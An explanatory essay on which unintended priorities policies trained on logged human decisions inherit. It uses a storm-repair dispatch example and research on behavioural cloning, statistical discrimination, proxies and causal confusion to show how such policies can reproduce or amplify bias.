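# What Hidden Objectives Do Policies Learned from Logged Human Decisions Inherit?

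## Logged decisions and the policies learned from them

Organisations that make the same kind of decision many times tend to keep records, and engineers can train software on them. For example, after a storm, an electric utility's dispatchers decide which repair crew goes to which fault and in what order, and the utility's computers store these choices. After some years the utility has thousands of them on file and trains a dispatch system on them. Nobody gives the system a full list of what matters in a repair order, so its priorities come from the file, from whatever number the engineers tell it to maximise, and from the way the learning method fills gaps in the record. The utility would defend some of the priorities in the file in public, but others may be old habits or injustices that appear in no manual. The question is which of these the trained system inherits, and which priorities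 it ends up with that no dispatcher had.

### What a log contains

A log of decisions is a stored record of situations, the actions people took in them and, often, what followed. One example is Oracle's *Outage Information File*, a format in which utilities supply outage records to one of the company's applications. Each row covers a group of customers who lost power at the same time and got it back at the same time. The utility has to enter both times, the number of customers, the control zone and the feeder (the line that supplies the area). It can add the location, the crews that worked on the fault, when the first crew set out and arrived, and a weighted customer count that gives extra priority to places like hospitals and schools. Such records accumulate quickly. *Typical models of the distribution system restoration process* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2026) uses 32,278 outages from six years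 at a single American utility.

The format has no column for why a crew went to one fault before another. It also doesn't list the other jobs the dispatcher considered, although an analyst could partly rebuild that list from the rows open at the same time. *View and report power outages*, a Massachusetts state page, lists a "reason for outage" among the items in the state's historical files, but this is the cause of the fault, not the reason for the order of repair.

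Much of what determines the order of repairs is never recorded in a database. PA Consulting's *Winter Storm Fern After Action Review* (2026) describes how Nashville Electric Service ranked its work after an ice storm in January 2026. At about four each morning, central control sent the service centres a spreadsheet that sorted outages mainly by number of customers, with a separate column for priority customers such as hospitals and water plants. The centres could then rearrange jobs to suit local conditions, and crews sometimes finished a minor job nearby because it was quick. For the first few days, crews reported back over a single radio channel. Electronic systems handled dispatch for the main distribution lines, while jobs on the low-voltage connections to homes were assigned on paper. An engineer who trained a system only on the electronic records would therefore have much of the job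 sequence but very little of the reasoning behind it.

A demonstrator is a person whose decisions serve as examples to learn from. Unrecorded information is anything the demonstrator knew and acted on that the log does not contain, such as a telephone call about a blocked road or a call from a councillor.

Donnot, Guyon and colleagues (2017), in *Introducing machine learning for power system operation support*, ran into the problem at RTE, which operates the French high-voltage grid. They wanted software that would imitate the dispatchers who re-route power when a line is about to overload. They had about 485,000 snapshots of the grid, taken every five minutes from November 2011 to August 2016, but the archive did not distinguish actions taken to protect the grid from routine tests of circuit breakers, so they tried to reconstruct the motive. They took the layout of the grid at one moment,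 imposed on it the production and demand recorded minutes or hours later, and simulated the result. If a line overloaded, the change that dispatchers had made in the meantime was plausibly protective, and a second step searched for the smallest part of that change that would have cleared the overload. For the first half of 2012, they simulated about 1.16 million grid states, of which 81,476 were unsafe. In 17,587 of those, a single action from the record would have made the grid safe.

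This method finds actions that would have protected the grid, but a dispatcher may have taken some of them for another reason. Donnot and colleagues also point to an advantage of learning from people. Dispatchers may rarely touch a breaker they know is in bad shape, and a system that learns from their choices can learn to avoid it too, even if no database records its condition. This is useful for breakers, but the system can learn any other regularity in the dispatchers' choices in the same way.

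### Policies, rewards and support

A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in situation s. The policy that produced the log is called the behaviour policy, written π_β. It need not be human. *Learning from the Test* (2026) lists random exploration, fixed rules and previously trained systems as possibilities, alongside expert demonstrations. When the behaviour policy is human, usually nobody has written it down, so analysts have to estimate it from the log, as *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) notes. π_β may also represent the decisions of many people, such as forty dispatchers over ten years, some of whom disagreed with one another.

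The reward is the number a learning system is built to maximize. Engineers choose it, and if they work from a log, they can compute it only from the columns they have, such as homes restored per hour. The recorded outcome is the result measured in the log, which may differ from the result people care about. The log includes the time power was restored, but not whether someone's insulin spoiled before the refrigerator came back on.

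Support means the situations and actions that occur in the log often enough to learn from. If no dispatcher ever sent the first crew to an outlying village, the log contains no direct evidence of how that would have gone. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that learning from a fixed record is harder than learning by trial and error partly because the learner cannot try the actions not taken to find out their consequences. The learned policy will also have to act in situations that the log does not cover.

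### Four uses of a log

Behavioural cloning uses pairs of situation and action to train a policy to predict, and so to copy, the logged action. The resulting policy approximates π_β, and training it requires no record of outcomes. *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* traces the idea to work by Pomerleau in 1988. Behavioural cloning treats every logged action as correct, which makes sense if the demonstrators were experts but less sense if they were tired or prejudiced.

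Offline reinforcement learning uses the situation and the action, as cloning does, but also the reward that followed and the next situation. Without trying any new actions, it has to find a policy that should earn high reward. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, judges a policy by the reward it collects when deployed, so a good fit to the logged data is not enough. Unlike cloning, this approach can make use of mediocre decisions. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the aim as finding and exploiting the good parts of the behaviour policy, where "good" means good according to the reward.

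Off-policy evaluation uses a log of past decisions to estimate how well a different policy, the target, would have done, without deploying it. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) defines the task so that the behaviour policy, which produced the log, may be unknown. The estimate's accuracy depends heavily on who or what produced the log. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, simulated a service with 10,000 items it could recommend and a target policy that favoured the ten best. A log concentrated on ten promising items gave as accurate an estimate with 1,000 observations as a log of random picks did with 100,000.

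Inverse reinforcement learning uses recorded situations and actions to infer the reward that the demonstrator seems to pursue. Donnot and colleagues assumed that French dispatchers choose the lowest-cost action that keeps the grid secure, given what they know. An inverse method would instead estimate the cost of each action by finding costs that make the dispatchers' recorded choices look sensible. Engineers can read the inferred reward as a description of the demonstrators, or train a new policy to maximise it. Either way, the method needs some assumption about how competently people pursue their goals, because a mistake and an odd preference can produce the same recorded actions.

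### Where such learning is in use

These methods fit recommendation systems most naturally, because the company designs the behaviour policy itself and knows its probabilities. Douglas and colleagues, one of whom works at Spotify, describe off-policy evaluation as a step before live tests of a new recommender, and they also name medicine and digital advertising as fields for it. *Learning from the Test* adds robotics and autonomous driving to the fields where offline reinforcement learning is attractive. In all of these fields, trial and error is slow, expensive or dangerous.

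*Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) describes research on 88,666 job applications to a Fortune 500 firm. Models that learned from past records which applicants to interview improved the hiring rate among those selected, but they selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. A different method deliberately selected some less familiar kinds of applicant. It improved the quality of those selected and more than doubled the share who were Black or Hispanic, so choosing better candidates did not require reducing diversity.

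A warehouse staffing system may be the closest parallel to the utility's dispatch system. In *Learning to Staff*, Kujanpää, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained policies at Amazon on 31,366 shifts in which managers moved workers between stations on sorting lines. Every five minutes, the log recorded each worker's assignment, the output of each stage and the state of the buffers between stages. The reward was throughput. In simulation, a policy trained to imitate all the managers' decisions achieved 1.6% more throughput than a replay of those decisions. Further training on the most productive shifts raised the gain to 2.1%, and offline reinforcement learning achieved a gain of 2.4%.

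The baseline somewhat favors the learned policies, because they can adapt when the simulator drifts away from what happened on the day, while replayed decisions cannot. Kujanpää and colleagues say the result does not show that the policies beat managers in reality. They also write that managers have considerable tacit knowledge that the recorded state leaves out, so they designed the system to make suggestions that a manager can override.

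*Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2024), a collaboration between Radboud University and the grid operator TenneT, describes a neural network trained to copy decisions about how to reconnect power lines inside substations so that none overloads. The decisions came from two rule-based programs, one of which checked that the grid would survive the loss of any single line from a chosen set. On a small simulated grid with no lines out of service, the network got through about 96% of test days without a collapse, compared with about 60% for doing nothing and 99.7% and 100% for the two programs. The network took under a thousandth of a second, while the more careful program took nearly five seconds. A few actions dominated the training examples, and de Jong and colleagues give that imbalance as one reason why the network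 often failed to predict the right action.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid Imitation Learning for Real-Time Service Restoration in Resilient Distribution Systems*, also used a program in place of people, training their system to restore service by imitating an optimisation program. Unlike a human dispatcher's objective, the program's objective is written in its code, so anyone can compare it with what the trained system does.

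*Event-Driven Deep RL Dispatcher for Post-Storm Distribution System Restoration* (2026) presents a learned policy that assigns repair crews after hurricanes and floods, using estimates of travel and repair time, crew availability and the value of each restoration. The elements of a storm dispatcher trained on a utility's own history exist, but in separate projects, since the RTE work used human decisions and this one assigns crews. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that utilities are adopting other kinds of AI to rank maintenance work and forecast demand. One expert in that article doubts that most utilities could reconstruct what information such a system had used, what it had done, or why. If so, a utility with no record of its dispatchers' reasons could end up with a system whose decisions are no easier to explain.

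### One crew and two districts

In an invented example, a storm has cut the power in district A, which is richer, and district B, which is poorer. There is only one repair crew, and the job in each district restores 100 homes and takes the same time. A dispatcher decides which district comes first. Either way, 100 homes get their power back after one repair and the other 100 after two, so the choice affects which district waits longer but not the total time that households spend without power.

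The utility's log contains 1,000 such choices. Dispatchers sent the crew to A first 800 times and to B first 200 times. The log records no differences between the 1,000 situations, so the behaviour policy is simply π_β(A) = 0.8 and π_β(B) = 0.2, and both actions have support. The log could look the same whether dispatchers chose at random with these probabilities or had a definite reason, good or bad, for each choice.

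The utility trains a system on those 1,000 rows. The columns for homes and hours give no reason to favour A, but the dispatchers favoured it four to one. When the next storm hits both districts, what objective will the system's choices serve?

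## What counts as a hidden objective

The dispatchers in the example sent the crew to district A first in four choices out of five. A reward of one point for each such choice would explain their record fairly well. A reward that would explain a pattern of choices is an as-if objective, whether or not anyone held it as a goal. A hidden objective is an as-if objective of a learned policy that the policy's designers neither stated nor intended. If the utility's system keeps favouring A, it has a hidden objective even if no dispatcher cared which district came first.

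Daniel Dennett argued that ascribing goals to a system makes sense to the extent that it helps predict the system's behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a score in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They take a candidate reward and work out how an agent pursuing it would behave at every level of competence. Then they pick the level that best predicts the actual choices and compare its predictions with those of a coin toss. In one example, a mouse moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best model gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the average log-probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a coin toss, it is ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. The log of 800 choices for A and 200 for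 B has the same 80/20 split, so "A first" also scores 0.19 as an account of the dispatchers' objective.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that such a score only measures how well a formal model fits a system, so it is not an objective fact about the system. They also point out that a goal has no obvious right level of detail. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, "A first" and "the richer district first" predict the same choices when there are only two districts, and their predictions differ only when a third district loses power.

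They also imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns, so wandering at random looks the same as seeking out the black hole. In the two districts, minimising the total time that households spend without power is an objective of this kind. The total is the same in either order, so every possible log is consistent with minimising it perfectly. A utility could truthfully claim that its dispatchers always kept the total as low as possible, but nobody would learn from this which district waits. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives such an objective a score of zero, because the choice cannot affect it.

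*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises Dennett's view that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system has goals. Even if this is right, a utility company still needs to know which description of the system will predict its choices in a storm unlike the earlier ones. That depends on what produced the pattern of choices seen so far.

### Five sources of the same pattern

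Suppose that a hospital was on A's line in 600 of the 1,000 choices, and the dispatcher chose A every time. In the other 400, neither line had a hospital, and the dispatcher chose each district 200 times. The log still shows 80% for A, though the dispatcher had no preference between the districts. Unrecorded information explains the 80%, because the log has no column for hospitals.

If an analyst adds that column, "Hospital first" scores 0.6 × 0.69 = 0.42, more than twice as much as "A first", because it predicts the 600 choices with certainty and gives even odds on the other 400. Without the column, the analyst can't test "Hospital first".

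Other histories fit the same 600 and 400 choices. In one, some of the demonstrators have a preference. The dispatchers who made the 600 choices cared more about people in A, while their colleagues had no such preference and split the other 400 evenly.

The 600 choices could also have come from dispatchers who think a repair in B takes two hours, perhaps because they remember an old line that the utility has since replaced. Every repair actually takes one hour. These dispatchers value every home equally and want to minimize the total time without power. They calculate that if the crew starts in A, A's 100 homes wait one hour and B's 100 wait three, for a total of 400 home-hours. If it starts in B, B's homes wait two hours and A's wait three, for a total of 500. So they always choose A. The true total is 300 home-hours either way, and B's residents wait longer because the dispatchers are wrong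 about the repair time.

An institution's rule could also explain the 600. Suppose the utility requires dispatchers to send the crew first to whichever district has more telephone reports of the outage. District A had more reports in 600 cases, and in 400 the counts were equal and the dispatchers alternated between districts. A dispatcher might dislike the rule and follow it anyway, so the priority is the utility's rather than the demonstrator's.

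Finally, the learning method can add an artefact that isn't in the log. Software that always picks the likelier district turns an 80% share for district A into 100%. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, describe a subtler effect in systems that rank social media posts by predicted clicks. Such a system gives the same prediction to all posts with the same recorded features. This removes the variation from unrecorded features, so a small average gap between groups has more influence on the ranking. In a simulation, they set the gap in click rates to 0.01, the spread from recorded features to 0.01 and the spread from unrecorded ones to 0.05. If those spreads are standard deviations, a random post from the favoured group has a higher actual click rate than a random post from the other group about 56% of the time, but a higher predicted click rate about 76% of the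 time. The users' bias is the same in both cases, and the increase comes from averaging over the unrecorded features.

### Taste, belief and error

Economists who study discrimination have a similar problem, and their terms cover part of this list. They call discrimination taste-based when a person dislikes dealing with a group and will accept a loss to avoid it, and statistical when the person lacks information about an individual and relies on the average for that individual's group. For instance, a dispatcher who cannot see which lines carry hospitals, but knows that A has more of them, might go to A by default.

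In the traditional account of statistical discrimination, the belief about the average is correct. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) adds the case in which it is wrong, as with the dispatchers who misjudge repair times in B. The hospital version is not discrimination by the economists' definition, which requires that the people treated differently be otherwise identical, but an analyst whose data lacked the hospital column could still mistake it for prejudice.

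Bohren and colleagues show why choices alone cannot settle the matter. In their model, an employer sees a noisy signal of a worker's productivity, such as a test score, and hires the worker if the signal reaches a threshold

s* = ((τ + η)/η) u − (τ/η) μ̂.

Here u is the expected productivity the employer demands from the worker's group, and μ̂ is the average productivity the employer believes the group to have. The employer also has beliefs about how tightly productivity clusters around that average (τ) and how precise the signal is (η). If τ and η are equal, the threshold is 2u − μ̂. An employer who requires a signal of 0 from men and 1 from women may think the sexes equally productive (μ̂ = 0 for both) but demand more from women (u = 0.5 instead of 0). Or the employer may demand the same from everyone (u = 0) but believe that women are less productive on average (μ̂ = −1 instead of 0).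 Any combination of u and μ̂ for women with 2u − μ̂ = 1 gives the same decisions, and Bohren and colleagues call the set of such combinations an isodiscrimination curve.

If two groups perform equally well and an employer still treats them differently, the standard conclusion is prejudice. But a false belief about their performance would produce the same result, so we can't distinguish the two from performance data alone. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 papers on discrimination published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Nearly half tested whether the source was prejudice or statistical inference, and only seven tested whether the beliefs were accurate.

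They also ran an experiment in which people acting as employers read profiles of workers and named the highest wage they would pay each one. The employers offered Americans less than Indians, although the Americans had, if anything, done slightly better on the task. When asked, the employers said they expected Americans to do much worse. This mistake explained most of the gap, which the standard test would have attributed to prejudice against Americans. After the researchers told them the true averages, the employers changed their offers in the direction that corrected the error.

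A utility could run similar checks. To test for unrecorded information, it could find out which lines served hospitals on each date and look at the 400 choices that involved no hospital. An even split among those would show that the dispatchers don't favour A, while 80% for A with or without a hospital would show that hospitals don't explain the pattern. To test for a mistaken belief, it could ask dispatchers how long they expect each repair to take, compare their answers with the recorded times, show them the difference and see whether their choices change. A rule should appear in the manual, apply to every dispatcher and stop having an effect when the utility changes it. If dispatchers still favour A after all these checks, the remaining explanation is a preference, which will probably vary from one dispatcher to another. An artefact is the easiest to detect, because the engineers can compare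 the trained system's choices with the log and retrain it by another method.

These checks can still leave some doubt, because a dispatcher's dislike of B may lead them to believe that B is slow to repair. Bohren and colleagues suggest that such a person is unlikely to respond to the correct figures. A dispatcher who does respond was probably just misinformed.

A longer log of the same kind would not help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two possible worlds produce the same records but require different actions, any procedure's chances of picking the right action in each world add up to at most one. The procedure therefore fails at least half the time in at least one of them. If a hospital is on B's line, B is the right choice under the hospital explanation and A is the right choice under the preference explanation. The analyst could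 not learn which explanation is right from a million more rows without a hospital column, but could from an experiment or reliable statements from the dispatchers.

### From logged choices to an unjust policy

The worry that a trained system will inherit injustice rests on an argument with four steps:

1. The logged choices served certain priorities.
2. The learner reproduces the regularities in those choices.
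3. So the learned policy serves the same priorities.
4. If those priorities were unjust, so is the policy.

Contrary to premise 1, people often act in ways that serve none of their priorities. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, give the example of a smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner has a weakness for crisps and used to keep only small bags in the house to avoid eating too many. The pantry detects that the bags are empty and orders bigger ones. It correctly predicts what the owner will eat, but its order goes against what the owner wants.

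Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem, because the designers want to know a mental state, such as a considered judgement, but must infer it from data that contain only behaviour. They think such problems arise almost wherever engineers train software on human behaviour, including the work of experts. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, so software that predicts a radiologist's reports will learn the effects of tiredness along with the expertise. The designers usually cannot correct for this, because the data do not record how long the radiologist had been working. A tired storm dispatcher at four in the morning may similarly send the crew to A because A is at the top of the screen. This habit does not fit neatly into any of the five sources. It is closest to a preference, but the dispatcher would reject it when rested.

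Agan and colleagues tested whether algorithms trained on hasty choices are more biased. Participants chose between films recommended by strangers, whose names the researchers assigned at random to suggest that they did or did not belong to the participant's own group. Participants favoured their own group, more so when rushed, and an algorithm trained on the rushed choices was more biased than one trained on the unhurried ones. The researchers then audited two Facebook algorithms in the United States and India. The algorithm that ranks friends' posts, which people scroll through quickly, placed posts by friends of another race or religion lower than users' stated interest in the posts would justify. The audit detected no bias in the algorithm that suggests new friends, a choice people make more carefully. The laboratory result is better evidence that haste matters, because the two Facebook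 algorithms differ in other ways and Facebook does not publish how they work.

As a remedy, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing quick behaviour with slower behaviour, and using a small sample of people's stated preferences to correct a much larger dataset. A utility could give experienced dispatchers fifty old cases, with time to think, and see where their answers differ from the log. Their answers could still be prejudiced, so this would not guarantee a just order of repair. Kleinberg and colleagues also accept that quick responses can be better than deliberate ones when people have had a lot of practice in predictable conditions, but big storms are not very predictable.

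Premise 2 assumes that the software learns to predict what people did. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) study software that predicts what happened next, and find that it can reverse a bias. Their main example is a police force that searches pedestrians for contraband. The officers act partly on suspicious behaviour that no form records, and the data show whether someone was carrying contraband only if an officer searched them. In an example with invented numbers, half of the people in each of two groups behave suspiciously, and 40% of these carry contraband, compared with 10% of the rest. Officers treat one group fairly, searching only the suspicious half, and find contraband in 40% of searches. They are prejudiced against the other group, so they search everyone in it and find contraband in 25% of searches. Software that learns from the search results will therefore rate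 the group that officers are prejudiced against as safer, and recommend searching it less.

Rambachan and Roth do not claim that this reversal always happens. Software inherits the officers' prejudice if engineers train it to predict the officers' decisions, and it can do so if they count everyone the officers did not search as innocent. The reversal can also fail if officers plant or ignore evidence, because the recorded search results are then wrong. Premise 2 therefore holds for a dispatch system that copies dispatchers, but it needs a separate argument for a system that predicts outcomes.

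The main objection to step 3 is that even a faithful copy can lose the priority behind the choices. In the hospital version, a system with no data on hospitals matches the log's totals if it sends the crew to A 80% of the time. But it would go to A in only about 480 of the 600 cases with a hospital on A's line, and in the other 120 the hospital would wait for the second repair. In the 400 cases without a hospital, it would choose A about 320 times and B about 80 times, whereas the dispatcher split them evenly. The copy therefore loses both the dispatcher's priority for hospitals and the equal treatment of the districts, even though the storms haven't changed.

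One objection to premise 4 is that a priority may be unjust because of the contempt behind it, and software has no contempt. But people in B wait as long for power under a system that copies a contemptuous dispatcher as they did under the dispatcher. Fair choices can also lead to an unfair policy, as in the hospital version, so whether the dispatchers were just does not settle whether the system is. Lawyers and philosophers disagree among themselves about how much the dispatchers' motives matter.

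### Neutral rules with unequal effects

The rule about telephone reports doesn't mention any district, but under it the crew goes to A far more often, perhaps because people in A can get through more easily. Does the utility then have the objective of favouring A?

One answer is no. The crew would go to B if B had more reports, so the rule's objective is to follow reports, and the longer wait in B is a side effect. Recent American policy on discrimination tends toward this view. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice (2025) removed liability for unequal effects from its regulations under Title VI, the civil rights law for programmes that receive federal money. The Education Department now treats school policies that harm one group more than others as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*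 (2026).

The other answer is to judge by effects, regardless of intent. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, discuss *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a Supreme Court case about a power company that required employees to have a high school diploma to transfer within the company. The rule applied to everyone, but it shut out Black employees who could do the jobs but lacked the diploma, partly because of discrimination in schools. The Court found the rule discriminatory, since the diploma had no bearing on the work.

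*Systemic Discrimination* separates direct discrimination, which responds to group membership itself, from systemic discrimination, which works through other characteristics shaped by earlier unfairness. In one experiment, hiring managers rated CVs with typically white or typically Black names. When the work experience was equally good, the names made little difference. When the CVs with Black names showed weaker experience, as earlier discrimination would have caused, the managers rated them about a fifth of a standard deviation lower, even though the researchers had explained where the difference in experience came from.

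Much of the disagreement is about which cases count as alike. The telephone rule treats districts equally if they are compared by the number of reports they have made, but it puts B at a disadvantage if they are compared by the number of homes without power. Someone has to choose between these comparisons, because the choice can't be derived from the log.

The law also has not settled what a claim of intent requires. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) describes a Maryland case in which parents say that a race-neutral admissions policy targets Asian American students. A court had dismissed the case because these students were not underrepresented compared with their share of applicants. The Supreme Court will decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination.

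Whether "A first" counts as a hidden objective of a trained system may depend on whether the log records the number of reports. The telephone rule already has an as-if objective, to go where the reports are, and "A first" is only a competing description of the same choices. If the log includes the number of reports, the system can learn the rule and will go to B when B has more of them. If the log leaves them out, the system can learn only that A usually comes first. It will then keep favouring A when B has more reports, and the utility can no longer defend its choices by pointing to a neutral rule.

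## What copying past decisions carries over

To train a policy by behavioural cloning, engineers choose a family of candidate policies and look for the one that makes the logged actions most probable. In practice they minimise a loss, which is minus the sum, over all rows of the log, of the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the logged action:

L(π) = −Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ).

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) describes this loss as ubiquitous in practice. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that developers of language models use it too. For these models, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next word or piece of a word.

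In the two-district log, no recorded feature distinguishes one storm from another, so a policy is a single number p, the probability of sending the crew to A first. The loss is −800 ln p − 200 ln(1 − p). It is smallest where 800/p = 200/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.8 and a loss of about 500. A coin toss (p = 0.5) has a loss of 693. A policy that goes to A 99% of the time has a loss of 929, because it gives each of the 200 choices of B a probability of only 1%.

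If the log has other columns, the same calculation applies to each combination of recorded features. Given enough data and a flexible enough family of policies, the minimising policy gives each action a probability equal to the share of rows with those features in which dispatchers took it. The calculation doesn't use the dispatchers' reasons or the results of their choices.

If the policy family contains the demonstrator's policy, the clone's behaviour approaches the demonstrator's as the log grows, however many decisions are made in a row. The family may lack that policy if, for instance, the demonstrator used information missing from the log. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that cloning can then do much worse than the best policy in the family, by a margin that grows with the number of consecutive decisions. A long storm requires many consecutive decisions, and each assignment changes where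 the crews are for the next one.

### A preference no dispatcher had

In the hospital version of the example, the dispatcher always chose A when its line served a hospital and chose it half the time otherwise. A clone trained without data on the hospital learns the average probability of choosing A, 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and applies it in every storm. The table shows how often each policy would send the crew to A first in the same 1,000 storms. One clone samples each action at random using the learned probabilities, and the other always takes the most likely action.

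| | Dispatcher | Clone that samples (expected) | Clone that takes the likeliest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital on A's line (600) | 600 | 480 | 600 |
| No hospital (400) | 200 | 320 | 400 |
| All storms (1,000) | 800 | 800 | 1,000 |

The sampling clone matches the dispatcher's total exactly, so an auditor who compared only totals would find nothing wrong. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, "Hospital first" (0.42) describes the dispatcher better than "A first" (0.19). For the clone, "A first" still scores 0.19, but "Hospital first" drops to 0.12. The clone has a district preference that nobody held, and its choices do not respond to the hospital at all.

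Adding a hospital column to the log lowers the minimum possible loss from 500 to 277, because the 600 hospital choices become perfectly predictable. Engineers can use such drops to find out which missing facts the dispatchers were acting on, if someone can still recover those facts.

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) treat the general case in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*. The closest an imitator can get to the expert is the expert's policy averaged over the unrecorded information, given everything in the record so far. Earlier steps can therefore help the imitator infer what wasn't recorded. For example, if a dispatcher has already sent a generator to a street, there may be a hospital on it.

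Shao and colleagues also consider disturbances that the expert didn't know about. In their example, airline staff set profit margins using knowledge of seasons and events that the dataset lacks, but the final prices also depend on fluctuating operating costs that the staff didn't know at the time. Ordinary cloning can copy the effects of these costs as if the staff had intended them. The utility would have the same problem if fallen trees diverted crews and the log recorded where the crews ended up instead of where the dispatcher sent them. The researchers use older parts of the record to filter out such disturbances, which works only if the disturbances stop being correlated after a known number of steps.

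In Rambachan and Roth's police example, a clone keeps the officers' prejudice but loses their skill at spotting suspicious behaviour, because the form records each person's group and not how they behaved. The officers searched the suspicious half of one group and everyone in the other. The clone would search a random half of the first group and everyone in the second. Its searches of the first group would find contraband 25% of the time, compared with 40% for the officers.

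A utility might not want a dispatch system that chooses at random, and would probably have it take the most likely action. The system would then never send the first crew to B. The hospital would get the first crew every time, but only because it has always been on A's line. If a hospital opened in B, the system would still send the first crew to A.

Engineers usually test a clone by how often it matches the dispatcher's choices, which favours the clone that takes the likeliest action. That clone matches the dispatcher in 80% of storms, and the sampling clone does so in 68%. An engineer who picks the more accurate clone will therefore get one that never sends the crew to B first.

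One problem is that a log records only the action taken, even if another was just as good. Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, avoided this on a simulated grid. They scored every available action by how far it would relieve the most heavily loaded line, and trained a network on all the scores. The network performed 17% better than the program whose choices it would otherwise have copied. In the two-district case, both orders would score the same on total time without power, so a network trained this way would learn an even split between them. But this method goes beyond copying, because it requires a simulator and a decision about what counts as a good result.

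### Stand-ins for a deleted column

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a program that a British medical school developed in the 1980s to sort applications, based on admission files from earlier years. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the human selectors apparently had. According to *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025), an employee observed the selectors' decisions over several years and adjusted the program to match them. To do this, he gave negative weights to being female and to being "non-Caucasian", the kind of adjustment that minimising the cloning loss makes automatically.

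Anyone who read that program could find and delete the two weights, but deletion is less effective when other columns carry the same information. Amazon trained an experimental recruiting tool on ten years of its own résumé data. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that the tool learned to penalise the word "women's" and to downgrade graduates of two all-women colleges.

Suppose the utility's dispatchers favoured district A because its residents are richer, and engineers delete household income from the log but leave the postcode in. If no postcode covers both districts, the clone will favour A exactly as before.

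A weaker stand-in can also do harm. Suppose the engineers delete both income and postcode, but the log still shows which of the two faults is on newer equipment. The newer equipment is in A in 900 of the 1,000 storms. The dispatchers ignored the equipment's age and chose A 80% of the time in either case, so they chose the newer equipment 720 times in A and 20 times in B, or 74% of the time. A clone that samples its actions will go to the newer equipment with probability 0.74, which takes it to A first in about 69% of storms. That is less than the dispatchers' 80%, but far from even. A clone that always takes the most likely action will always go to the newer equipment, and so to A in 90% of storms, which is a larger disparity than the dispatchers produced, even though the engineers removed every mention of the districts.

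Deleting columns can also have unexpected effects in models that are not clones. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) is the full account of the study of 88,666 job applications that Gajane and colleagues summarised. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the model that deliberately tried less familiar applicants, the Black and Hispanic share of those it selected fell from 24% to 14%, and the Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. The model no longer had the information that many applicants were Asian, so it rated Asian applicants with unusual education or work histories as less familiar than before. It too had access to columns such as geography that may be correlated with the deleted ones.

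### One policy from many dispatchers

The 80% for A could also come from dispatchers who disagree, some always choosing A and others choosing it half the time. The clone's 0.8 is then an average that matches no single dispatcher's policy. Each logged decision counts equally, so the dispatchers who worked the most storms have the most influence on it.

If the log names the dispatcher who made each decision, the loss is lower when the clone learns a separate policy for each dispatcher. The utility then has to decide whose policy to use. Pooling the rows settles this without any discussion. Companies that buy such software may not be able to find out whose judgement it copies. *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning based automated hiring* (2022) notes that an employer probably doesn't know the attributes of the people whose gradings trained its hiring tool.

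Pooling can even produce a policy with no coherent order of priorities when every dispatcher has one. Suppose three dispatchers with equal numbers of rows rank three districts A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. When A and B lose power, two of the three dispatchers start with A. When B and C do, two start with B, and when C and A do, two start with C. A clone that takes the most likely action therefore puts A before B, B before C and C before A.

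### Causes and correlates

A clone can also copy the right actions by relying on the wrong cues. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian, and it drives better.

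de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier results from a realistic driving game. Networks that received the car's past positions predicted the demonstrators' actions better than networks without them. When they drove, they covered about half the distance, with nearly twice as many collisions. A good score on held-out rows of the log is therefore no protection, since the misleading correlation holds in those rows too.

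*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on one common source of error, the previous action. Demonstrators often repeat their last action, so a clone can predict them well by repeating it too. A storm dispatcher who has sent one crew to A may send the next there because the damage remains. A clone that has learned only to repeat would keep sending crews to A after the damage was repaired.

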